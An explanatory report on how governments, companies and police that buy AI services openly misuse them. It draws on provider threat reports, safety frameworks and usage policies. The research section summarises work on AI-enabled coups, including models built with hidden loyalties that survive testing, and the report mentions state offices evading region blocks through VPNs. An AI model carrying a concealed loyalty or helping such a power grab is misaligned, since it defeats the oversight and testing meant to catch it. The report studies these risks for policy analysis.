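# Misuse of AI by legitimate, accountable customers

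## Who counts as a legitimate and accountable customer

Governments, companies, political parties and their contractors buy artificial intelligence (AI) services openly, and some use them to harm people. Unlike the criminals, terrorists and hackers who also misuse AI, these customers are known to the seller and constrained to some degree by a court, regulator, electorate or contract. The harms include surveillance by state agencies and propaganda that firms produce for paying clients.

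Two cases show the difference. Hackers stole AI keys, the passwords that customers' software uses to call a model, from companies they had broken into. Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, suspects them of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. On paper, all of that activity belonged to the company whose key was stolen. Israel's Ministry of Defense, by contrast, had its own subscriptions to Microsoft's cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services after finding support for parts of a newspaper report on mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians.

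When a key is stolen, the provider has to notice the theft and disable the key. Microsoft knew who its customer was from the start, but it had to learn what the customer was doing and then decide whether to keep selling to it.

### Terms

A provider is a company that supplies an AI model, or a cloud or software service built on one. The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account or contract with the provider. The end user is whoever operates the system, often the customer's employee or contractor. One person can move between these roles. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, if someone opens an account with a work email address, their employer may link that account to its own, and the employer's administrator may then be able to monitor and control the person's account.

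Misuse is intentional use of an AI system in a way that wrongfully harms others, whether or not it breaks a law or a contract. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse more narrowly, as a user intentionally having the system cause harm "against the intent of the developer". Under that definition, a harmful use is no longer misuse if the developer agrees to it, which matters a lot when the user is a government with a negotiated contract. The broader definition requires a moral judgement about what is wrongful, so people who disagree about, say, bulk interception of phone calls will also disagree about whether a ministry that does it with AI is misusing the system. But a definition based on the provider's consent or local law would leave no room to ask whether a permitted use was harmful.

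A threat model states who might cause harm, by what means, and which defences would stop them. In the stolen key case, the threat is a thief with a leaked password, and defences include better key storage and alarms for odd traffic. In the ministry case, authorised staff are using a service their employer pays for, so better passwords don't help. The remaining defences are contract terms, audits, outside scrutiny and the provider's willingness to lose the sale.

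### Who holds a contract with whom

Several companies may stand between the developer of a model and the person typing:

developer → cloud seller or software integrator → customer → end user

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which is draft voluntary guidance, separately lists cloud companies, hosting platforms, firms that adapt models, application developers and deployers in the AI supply chain. Some customers buy directly from the model's developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, such a customer may build Claude into products for its own customers, whom the contract calls "Users". The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service.

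When a customer buys access to an AI model through a cloud service, the company that sells the model may not be the one that runs it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, on Anthropic's terms, and AWS as the seller of the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. AWS hosts and manages Bedrock for both, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* confirm for Claude. A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock therefore has a contract about permitted uses with Anthropic but runs the model on AWS's machines.

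US government agencies often buy through a reseller. One reseller, Carahsoft, distributes a government edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The agency places its order with Carahsoft and also accepts terms with Anthropic. Anthropic may cut off the agency if it breaks those terms or if Carahsoft fails to pay Anthropic, even though the agency may have no control over Carahsoft's payments.

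The longest chains involve integrators, which build finished products on another company's model. A police department that buys case-analysis software has a contract with the software firm, which has one with the model's developer. The department and the developer may have no agreement with each other. If a detective then misuses the product, the developer's contractual dispute is with the software firm, the software firm's is with the department, and only the department employs the detective. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies at different places in the chain differ in what they can do about misuse. The developer can retrain the model or close the integrator's account, but the department is usually best placed to find out why an officer ran a particular search.

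### Four properties that people run together

A legitimate customer has a recognised legal or public standing, and the provider knowingly serves it. An accountable customer is one that others can identify and that answers to a court, a regulator or an electorate, or is bound by a contract. Neither label implies that the customer obeys the law. There are therefore four properties to check: others can identify the customer, the provider knowingly serves it, it acts lawfully, and it answers to someone able to punish it. Having one of these properties does not guarantee that a customer has any of the others.

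Suppose prosecutors publish the name of a foreign intelligence officer who used an AI model to break into a ministry's email. The officer can now be identified but is still not a legitimate, accountable customer, because no provider agreed to serve them, the break-in was a crime where it happened, and their government will not hand them over. The details a provider collects may also reveal little about the organisation behind an account. The AWS customer agreement (2026), for example, requires a valid email address and a means of payment to open one.

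A customer can be welcome without having any of the other three properties. A provider that sells subscriptions to anyone with a payment card knowingly accepts people it cannot name, and some of them will commit fraud from places where no court will pursue them.

A customer can also act lawfully without being open about its identity or accountable to anyone. In a country without privacy law, a security bureau may legally profile the government's critics from an account in a false name, with no oversight by judges or voters. If the critics live abroad, the same profiling may be a crime there, which raises the question of whose law counts.

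An employee might borrow a colleague's login to look up a former partner. The provider does not know the employee and never agreed to the search, which is probably illegal. The employer can still dismiss the employee, and a prosecutor can bring charges.

Some customers are more accountable than others, and a contract may bind a government less tightly than it binds a company. If a third party sues Anthropic because a commercial customer broke the usage policy (the provider's published rules on what its service may be used for), the customer must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment. In the government edition of the contract, Anthropic gives up that protection where the customer is a federal agency subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, a statute that limits the payments agencies may promise. Such an agency is less accountable to its supplier, though it still answers to courts, Congress and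 voters.

### Neighbouring problems

Anonymous abuse is the easiest to distinguish from misuse by legitimate, accountable customers. *Regulating AI Agents* divides the misuse of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, into cases where malicious actors deploy their own agents and cases where they hijack other people's. This covers a thief with a stolen access key, but it covers a ministry misusing software it has paid for only if the ministry counts as a malicious actor. A supplier that wants to keep the ministry's contract has reasons not to call it one.

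Foreign state hackers are harder to classify because a government backs them. Anthropic describes an operation, consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators used Claude to build phishing sites and to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. This is state misuse of AI, but it falls outside this report's subject because there is no sign that Anthropic had knowingly agreed to supply a Russian intelligence service. The same conduct would fall within the subject if the service had bought the model under a signed contract.

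A developer's own staff or management can abuse its AI without any customer being involved. *Position* (2026) names governments and model providers as the two groups placed to dictate AI behaviour at scale, and treats the providers' central control of their models as a danger in itself. For example, an engineer could secretly train a model to favour one party. Such an engineer has authorised access, as some end users do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) bases its account of insider risk on authorised access, and its examples include Edward Snowden, who had access to classified information as a contractor for the US National Security Agency. A police officer who abuses a police database is also an insider, but the organisation whose trust the officer breaks is the customer, and the customer runs the logs and audits that might catch the officer.

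Accidents do not count as misuse because nobody intends them. Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft also leaves out accidental harm. Whether harm is accidental depends partly on what the customer knows. An agency that buys a faulty fraud detector and wrongly cuts off people's benefits has made a mistake. If its managers learn of the fault and keep the system running because it saves money, the harm that follows is no longer accidental.

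### Five hard examples

Most real cases have some of the four properties but not all. The Israeli ministry comes closest to having all four. *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that a North Carolina police department's audit found 31 personal searches by one officer, allegedly to track her boyfriend's ex-wife. Flock's cameras read number plates automatically. The officer faces a criminal charge over the computer access, according to *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (FOX LA, 2026).

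The other three examples come from Anthropic's 2026 threat report. A subscriber who was probably an independent consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The users of three accounts in Iran worked in or for state propaganda institutions. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France, ran about 70 fake news sites.

| Example | Identified? | Knowingly served? | Acting lawfully? | Answers to someone able to punish? |
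|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry on a commercial cloud | Yes, from the start | Yes, under contract | Disputed; Microsoft acted on its own terms of service | Yes: courts and voters at home, and the provider through the contract |
| Police officer's personal search on a police system | Yes, through the department's audit | The department, yes; the personal search, no | Allegedly not; the officer faces a charge | Yes: employer and prosecutor |
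| Consultant with an ordinary subscription, building for a security service | Only as a likely description | The subscriber, yes; the security service, no | Doubtful; the design bypassed a legal need for court orders | The consultant, to the provider's terms; the service, weakly |
| State office reaching a blocked service through a VPN | Only after an investigation | No | Breaks the provider's rules; probably permitted at home | To its own superiors, and hardly to anyone outside |
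| Marketing agency running fake news sites | Only after an investigation | An account existed; nothing suggests the provider knew its purpose | Not established | Yes, in principle: French courts and regulators |

In the police officer's case, the answers differ for the customer and the end user. The department is clearly a legitimate customer, but the officer allegedly used its access for private purposes. Accountability worked in this case only because somebody ran an audit. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* (2026) reports that many agencies have few safeguards against abuse by individual officers.

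The consultant was Anthropic's paying subscriber, but the consultant's client, a state security service, received the product without ever appearing on the account. An identity check on the subscriber could have found nothing wrong. The advertising agency raises a related difficulty. It is a real firm that can be taken to court, but Anthropic could not confirm which clients had commissioned and paid for its articles.

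The Iranian offices are state bodies, but they were not approved customers. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the operators registered using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. They then repeatedly named their institutions and roles to the model, which helped Anthropic trace them. Their case is therefore weaker evidence for a threat model about legitimate, accountable customers. It shows that government offices will use commercial AI for covert propaganda, but it is little evidence of what happens when a provider has chosen to serve such an office, because the defence that failed was the one against unauthorised access.

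The same caution applies to much of what providers publish about state misuse. Anthropic writes that the actors in every surveillance case in its report tried to get around its controls. A government customer with a signed contract and permission for what it does would have no controls to evade, so it would be unlikely to appear in such a report.

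## Whether AI safety frameworks neglect these customers

Approved customers seldom appear in providers' threat reports, and they may be missing from AI safety planning as well. Most leading AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for testing their strongest models for severe risks and limiting those risks. A critic could argue in four steps that these plans neglect legitimate, accountable customers:

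1. Developers picture misusers as individuals or covert groups.
2. Their defences assume that identity checks and the prospect of punishment deter misuse.
3. Institutions can do more harm than individuals, and punishment deters them less.
4. A large risk therefore lacks defences.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, which is that nothing outside the frameworks covers the gap.

### Who developers have in mind

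*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys twelve developers' frameworks, as published by April 2026, for descriptions of possible attackers. It covers offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a coding start-up, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Meta includes groups with extensive resources, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe any attackers. Most of the descriptions concern skill and money and do not specify whether the attacker is a person, a firm or a government.

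The best evidence against the first premise is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which considers more powerful misusers as models become more capable. If a model could help someone with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants developers to show that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become much more dangerous. If a model could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons, Anthropic considers teams with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The highest threshold is for models that could automate the work of leading research teams, which Anthropic fears could upset the global balance of power. At that threshold, the safety argument should cover all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and all insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO".

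A security agency with a Claude subscription would be a state-backed user, so this wording covers legitimate customers, but only at an extreme level of capability. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The safety arguments are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

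Governments appeared in an earlier version too. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. Zhang reports that by February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help such programmes. In this scenario the government is building weapons, and it may or may not be a customer of the provider.

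OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a narrower range of actors. For biological and chemical weapons, these are mainly "novice" actors and "non-state actors". For the most capable hacking models, OpenAI fears that "unilateral actors", a term broad enough to include a government, could break into military or industrial systems. The framework is more than a year old but still in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company used it to assess an unreleased model called Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

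Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" use a deployed or stolen model's critical capabilities to cause harm. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google is concerned with "low to medium resourced actors". It treats states as possible thieves when it discusses how closely to guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google writes that a model with strong hacking skills "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors".

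Google also watches for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so cause large-scale harm. It calls this category exploratory and does not specify who the misuser would be, so the category would apply equally to a ruling party's media office and a criminal gang.

The definition of misuse in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper does not limit "the user" to one person, so a company or a ministry qualifies. However, the paper's example is a hacker attacking critical infrastructure, and Shah and colleagues summarise the driver of misuse as "The user is an adversary". They classify harms that arise between several people or organisations, with no single party at fault, as "structural risks". They leave these out of the paper, arguing that such risks often require new norms or institutions. If five agencies each bought a lawful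 tool and together ended up watching a whole population, the result would probably count as structural.

Independent researchers tend to describe the misuser similarly. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews safeguards against "attackers or malicious users". One of its main findings is that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, get past safeguards about half the time. This finding hardly matters for a customer whose contract permits the use, though it matters a great deal for criminals. Zhang, citing the report's 2026 edition, treats CBRN weapons and hacking as the most prominently flagged misuse threats.

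Zhang addresses vague descriptions by profiling attackers on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. An intelligence service would score highly on most of them, so the taxonomy can describe institutions. But it has no attribute for legal standing or for the attacker's relationship with the provider, so a drug cartel and a ministry with equal staff and budgets would receive the same profile. This omission suits the taxonomy's purpose, because Zhang designed it for developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download, and these developers often have no contract to enforce or account to close.

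The first premise is therefore false as stated. Developers do plan for states and rich organisations, but mostly as weapons builders, thieves or intruders. They give much less attention to paying customers under contract who use the product to hurt people.

### Which harms count

The frameworks also set a very high threshold for harm. OpenAI defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars. If a government used a model to find and jail 300 journalists, the harm would not meet this definition.

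OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if it passes five tests, including one for size. The harm must also be plausible and measurable. It must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable". State surveillance fits the last two tests poorly. Secret police long predate AI, and a society can lose its free press gradually, over ten years, and may later win it back. Surveillance with AI could still count as "net new", though, because reading every private message in a country used to require an impossible number of staff.

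OpenAI applied similar reasoning to persuasion, which it now handles outside the framework. It relies on its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, on investigations of covert influence operations, and on what it calls solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Anthropic likewise leaves concerns short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Much of what the critic calls neglect is therefore a division of labour, because the companies wrote these frameworks for catastrophes and left slower, smaller harms to other documents and teams.

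Developers also have a reason to concentrate on amateurs. They want to know how much harm a model adds, and a state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a chatbot's advice on pathogens. Google expects actors with low to medium resources to benefit most from AI help with CBRN weapons. The third premise, that institutions can do more harm, is about total harm rather than added harm, so it can be true even if the frameworks have the right priorities for weapons.

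For surveillance, however, AI probably adds more harm when the user is a powerful institution than when the user is an amateur. A lone stalker with a language model still has no access to phone records or border databases, and no power of arrest. A security ministry may have all of these and lack only the analysts to read what it collects, which a model can do. If so, a method built around amateurs will underestimate the harm.

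Developers might notice such a gap if they routinely searched for dangers that nobody had listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The companies concentrate instead on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN weapons and hacking. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good unwritten habits would look worse than it is. Even so, a company that leaves a kind of customer out of its framework at the start usually has no stated procedure for finding the omission later.

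*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) traces the problem to how developers assign fault. OpenAI studies whether a model could replicate itself and commit seriously harmful crimes, "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Singhal objects that this description leaves out the person who gives the instruction, and argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the people who deploy and use the model. The criticism is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which has separate safeguards against malicious users. It applies better to approved customers, who can still do great harm with a perfectly obedient model.

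### What the defences assume

The main defences try to stop misuse outright, so the second premise, that they rest on identity checks and punishment, is mostly wrong. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal works the same way whether or not the provider knows the user's name. They also run classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs), watch for suspicious patterns and protect the weights from theft.

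A customer's identity matters when it wants some of these restrictions lifted. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it still publishes, describe reviewing potential partners for their "overall trustworthiness" and the benefit of what they intend to do. This vetting serves as a "compensating control" when the company adjusts its usual safeguards for a partner. Anthropic's current policy still includes exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. OpenAI lists "Trust-based Access" among its possible safeguards. With this safeguard, the developer claims that the people who get the model will not use it in the harmful way, so the developer does not have to make that use impossible.

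This is sensible against terrorists, because few of them could pass a background check on a research institute. A government department or a large company passes easily, and the provider learns little from the check about what the institution will do next year under different leadership. Anthropic's second criterion, the intended use, is more helpful, and Shah and colleagues discuss restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted "use cases" as well as vetted groups. Both approaches depend on the customer describing its plans honestly and keeping to them.

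A Google rule of thumb could mislead in the same way. When judging a model's remaining risk, Google's staff may consider that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than public ones. That is reasonable if the danger is one bad actor among millions of users, but a private deployment for an intelligence agency has very few users, so the risk depends almost entirely on who they are.

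### When accountability deters

The third premise includes a claim about deterrence that a simple formula can test. Suppose that a would-be misuser compares the gain from misuse with the punishment to expect. Punishment deters misuse when:

chance of notice × chance of tracing × chance of sanction × penalty > gain

The chance of notice is the probability that somebody notices the misuse. The chance of tracing is the probability that they then work out who did it, and the chance of sanction is the probability that someone punishes the culprit once identified. The penalty and the gain are in the same units. All the numbers below are invented, and the gain is 10 in every row.

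| Misuser | Notice | Tracing | Sanction | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous actor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 100 | 18 | Yes |
| Known institution | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | No |
| Known institution, better notice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 100 | 15 | Yes |
| Known institution, firmer sanctions | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | No |
| Known institution, both | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | Yes |

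The anonymous actor is harder to trace than the known institution but faces six times the expected penalty. The institution is certain to be identified, which multiplies its expected penalty by 2.5, but its lower chance of being noticed divides that penalty by five, and its lower chance of being sanctioned divides it by three.

Misuse by an institution's staff may often go unnoticed because they work on systems the institution controls, their requests can look like ordinary office work, and the victims may never learn what happened. It took an audit to expose the North Carolina officer, and Microsoft acted against the Israeli ministry only after a newspaper report. Sanctions may be unlikely because the provider would lose revenue, or because the prosecutors report to the same government as the culprits.

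If the chance of notice rises to 0.5 and the chance of sanction to 0.9, the known institution faces an expected penalty of 45, well above the anonymous actor's 18. Accountability then works as intended, because the institution has an address, assets and a reputation to lose. Better notice alone would put the institution's penalty above the anonymous actor's, while firmer sanctions alone would fall just short, but slightly different numbers would change that result.

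Because the terms are multiplied, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. If the law allows a harmful use and the provider has agreed to it in the contract, nobody can impose a sanction, so even perfect records would not deter the customer. The formula can show how to deter customers from breaking rules, but not how to prevent harm that the rules permit.

It also treats the institution as a single calculating person. In practice, shareholders or taxpayers may pay the fine while the official who ordered the misuse keeps the benefit, which makes the real penalty smaller for that official. The gain may also far exceed 10 for a government that expects misuse to keep it in office. However, large organisations contain many potential witnesses, and a long-running programme gives them repeated opportunities to notice the misuse. If the chance of notice is 0.1 each month and the months are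 independent, the chance that someone notices within ten months is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. With a 0.3 chance of sanction, the expected penalty is about 20. But if each month's misuse is worth 10, the institution has gained 100 by then, so deterrence would require earlier discovery or a much larger penalty.

### Research on powerful misusers

Outside the frameworks, researchers have written at length about misuse by people in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The paper describes several ways AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project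 could build in a hidden loyalty that survives testing and appears only after an army has adopted the system. A few senior people could keep for themselves the strongest AI capabilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

Some of these plotters would be a provider's customers and others would run the provider, so Davidson and colleagues make recommendations to both companies and governments. They want developers to enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems among several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

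The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than people, not based on any AI-enabled coup that has happened. Still, it shows a weakness in relying on accountability. A government that answers to courts and voters when it signs a contract may use the AI it buys to escape their control. A successful coup would reduce the chance of sanction in the deterrence formula to almost zero, leaving the risk of failure as almost the only deterrent.

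Surveillance scholars and human rights organisations have studied existing cases. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including many liberal democracies. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by police in Xinjiang and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, including unusual electricity use. The misusers in this literature are police forces and ministries acting openly under their own authority.

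Most of this research concerns purpose-built tools, such as face recognition, which AI misuse researchers have sometimes excluded from their work. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes judging a general-purpose system by whether "bad actors" could use it for a given harm, how well it would serve them, and whether anyone does so in practice. It sets aside systems designed for one narrow task, such as a program built to identify certain faces. That limit is fair for one paper, but general-purpose models can now do much of the analysis that a surveillance agency once did with specialised software or by hand, so the two bodies of research increasingly describe the same customers.

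Providers' threat reports also describe cases of surveillance for state bodies. Given all this work, it is hard to argue that the field has overlooked powerful misusers. A narrower claim of neglect still holds, because the frameworks contain little guidance on what a provider should do when a customer it knowingly accepted causes harm short of catastrophe.

### Misuse with full permission

Some AI safety researchers argue that "misuse" covers two dangers that need different remedies. One is that AI gives weak actors more power to attack than everyone else has to defend. The usual example is a sect like Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s but might have succeeded with an expert AI assistant. The other is that AI gives already powerful people far more power over everyone else. A president could use it to stay in office illegally, or the head of an AI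 company could use it to take over a country.

Refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge address bioterrorism. Better computer security helps somewhat against both bioterrorism and secret power grabs, since it stops outsiders from stealing a model. But security only keeps out unauthorised people, so strengthening it would not stop a president or company head who is authorised to use the model. On this view, a company that presents its work against bioterrorism as a solution to misuse in general makes itself look safer than it is, and may draw money away from measures such as transparency that would make a secret power grab harder.

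One reply is that refusals can restrain authorised users too. A well-trained model would probably refuse to help a company head plan a coup, so the plotter would need a version without safeguards. Developers keep such versions for testing and can require several people to approve access. The more reliably the ordinary model refuses, the more the plotter depends on colleagues who might object. Anthropic's recommendation of controls that bind even the chief executive follows similar logic.

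This reply works best for spectacular crimes. Much abuse of power consists of routine tasks, such as translating intercepted calls, merging two databases or ranking names on a list. A model cannot reliably determine whose calls it is translating, and if it refused all such tasks it would be useless to honest officials. Controls on insiders do not help either, because the person using the model is doing the job as assigned.

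An ordinary customer, however, has less control over a model than the head of an AI company does. When the provider hosts the model, the customer never holds the weights, and the provider can still change the safeguards, monitor for abuse or close the account. The argument about authorised actors therefore applies most strongly to developers' own leaders and to customers that run a model on machines they control. It also applies to a government that can force a developer to hand over its model or drop its restrictions. The remaining checks on such a government are political and legal, and the developer cannot supply them by itself.

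## What providers check and permit before granting access

A provider is freest to turn a customer away before signing a contract, when the customer does not yet depend on its product. For example, if a democracy's interior ministry wants an AI model to search case files, translate seized documents and rank tips from the public, the provider can check who the ministry is, where it is and what it plans to do, and then write limits into the contract.

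### From application to contract

A provider can easily confirm a ministry's identity. US law also forbids American companies to deal with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions lists, or with companies at least half owned by listed parties, so a provider needs to check the applicant and its owners against those lists. Few police forces are listed, even among those with poor human rights records, so the provider learns little from this check about how the ministry treats people.

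Region rules similarly screen customers by location and ownership. Anthropic requires US agencies that buy through a reseller to follow its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries where it offers its services. Since September 2025, it has also excluded firms that are more than half owned from unsupported countries such as China, wherever they are based. These rules exclude a children's hospital in an unsupported country but not an abusive agency in a supported one.

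A provider learns more from the planned use, but providers have not always asked about it. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that in November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. OpenAI has since brought back advance approval for some sensitive work. In October 2025, its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The version in force since 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement, so the ministry's police work now needs approval too.

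OpenAI reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An approval covers only the partner, use and conditions reviewed. If OpenAI approved a ministry's use of a model to translate seized documents, the ministry would need a new approval before using the model to screen travellers at the border.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a fuller test for government partners in its principles for national security partnerships. The test covers democratic governance, individual rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. Being a US ally "is not enough on its own". But strategic alignment may count in favour of a country that does not fit "neatly within a democracy-based framework", so OpenAI could approve an ally with weak courts.

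If the ministry buys finished software, the provider's direct customer is the software firm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone in the chain, including "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", but Anthropic depends on the firms in between to pass the rules on. Its contract terms for customers on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) required them to use "reasonable efforts" to keep their own customers and end users within the policy. A software firm might meet that standard by copying the policy into its terms and responding to complaints, without looking at what a detective searches for. For workplace subscriptions, Anthropic requires the customer to tell its staff that the policy applies to them.

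OpenAI requires prior approval for a company that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for one that only builds a model into its own product. The ministry's use of such a product for police work would still need approval, but OpenAI's policy does not specify whether the software firm or the ministry should apply.

### What the published policies forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on surveillance, campaigning, high-stakes decisions and weapons. CBRNE in OpenAI's wording means CBRN weapons plus explosives.

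| Subject | Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking of people without consent, including "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private information without authorisation; no "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" |
| Political campaigning | Allowed if honest; no content that "falsely appears to come from" a real candidate or campaign | No "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference" |
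| High-stakes decisions | A qualified person "must meaningfully review" the model's recommendation; police and criminal justice decisions prohibited | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" |
| Weapons | No use to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", or for targeting software | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" |

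The two companies differ most on policing and politics. Anthropic prohibits using its models to "make or suggest" law enforcement decisions, including decisions to investigate. The ministry's analysts would probably break this rule if they asked Claude to rank 200 tips by how urgently detectives should follow them up, even if a detective then read them all. OpenAI could approve the same task if a person reviewed the result.

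Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing the news site Semafor, reported in 2025 that these rules had caused problems for lawful customers such as the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), was even broader. It prohibited every official law enforcement application except back-office work and data analysis for purposes such as finding missing persons.

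Anthropic has loosened its rules on political use twice. The 2024 policy prohibited promoting any candidate, party or issue. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, after users complained that it also blocked civic education and policy research. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the policy now in force no longer contains the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting". OpenAI still prohibits campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A party could therefore use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to write a different truthful leaflet for each type of voter.

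Anthropic tightened its rules on covert influence in the same revision. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The company gathered its scattered rules on covert influence into one section, which also prohibits selling such campaigns as a service. It also lowered the threshold for suspending a customer's access. Rijo notes that Anthropic previously reserved the right to do so if "we learn" of a violation, and now needs only to "suspect" one.

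Google and Microsoft have comparable rules. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also prohibited automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights in fields such as employment and welfare, unless a human supervises them. Two months later, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services required human oversight of consequential decisions and prohibited persistent tracking of people without valid consent. It also barred US police departments from using the services for facial recognition. Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to apply for access to its face recognition service and name an approved use.

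### The government exception

Under Anthropic's published rules, the ministry could use Claude for legal research but probably not for most of its intended work. For that work, it would need a government exception, a contract term that gives a government customer different restrictions from those in the published policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". That wording has been the same since June 2024, although the rules around it have changed.

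As worded, the exception lets Anthropic relax any use restriction in the policy, including those on weapons and surveillance, as long as the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The policy gives no outside body a part in that decision, and it does not commit Anthropic to disclose which customers have exceptions or what they allow.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) describes the company's first exceptions to its usage restrictions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples include combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions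 covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 in the company's risk scheme, which at the time included every Claude model on sale.

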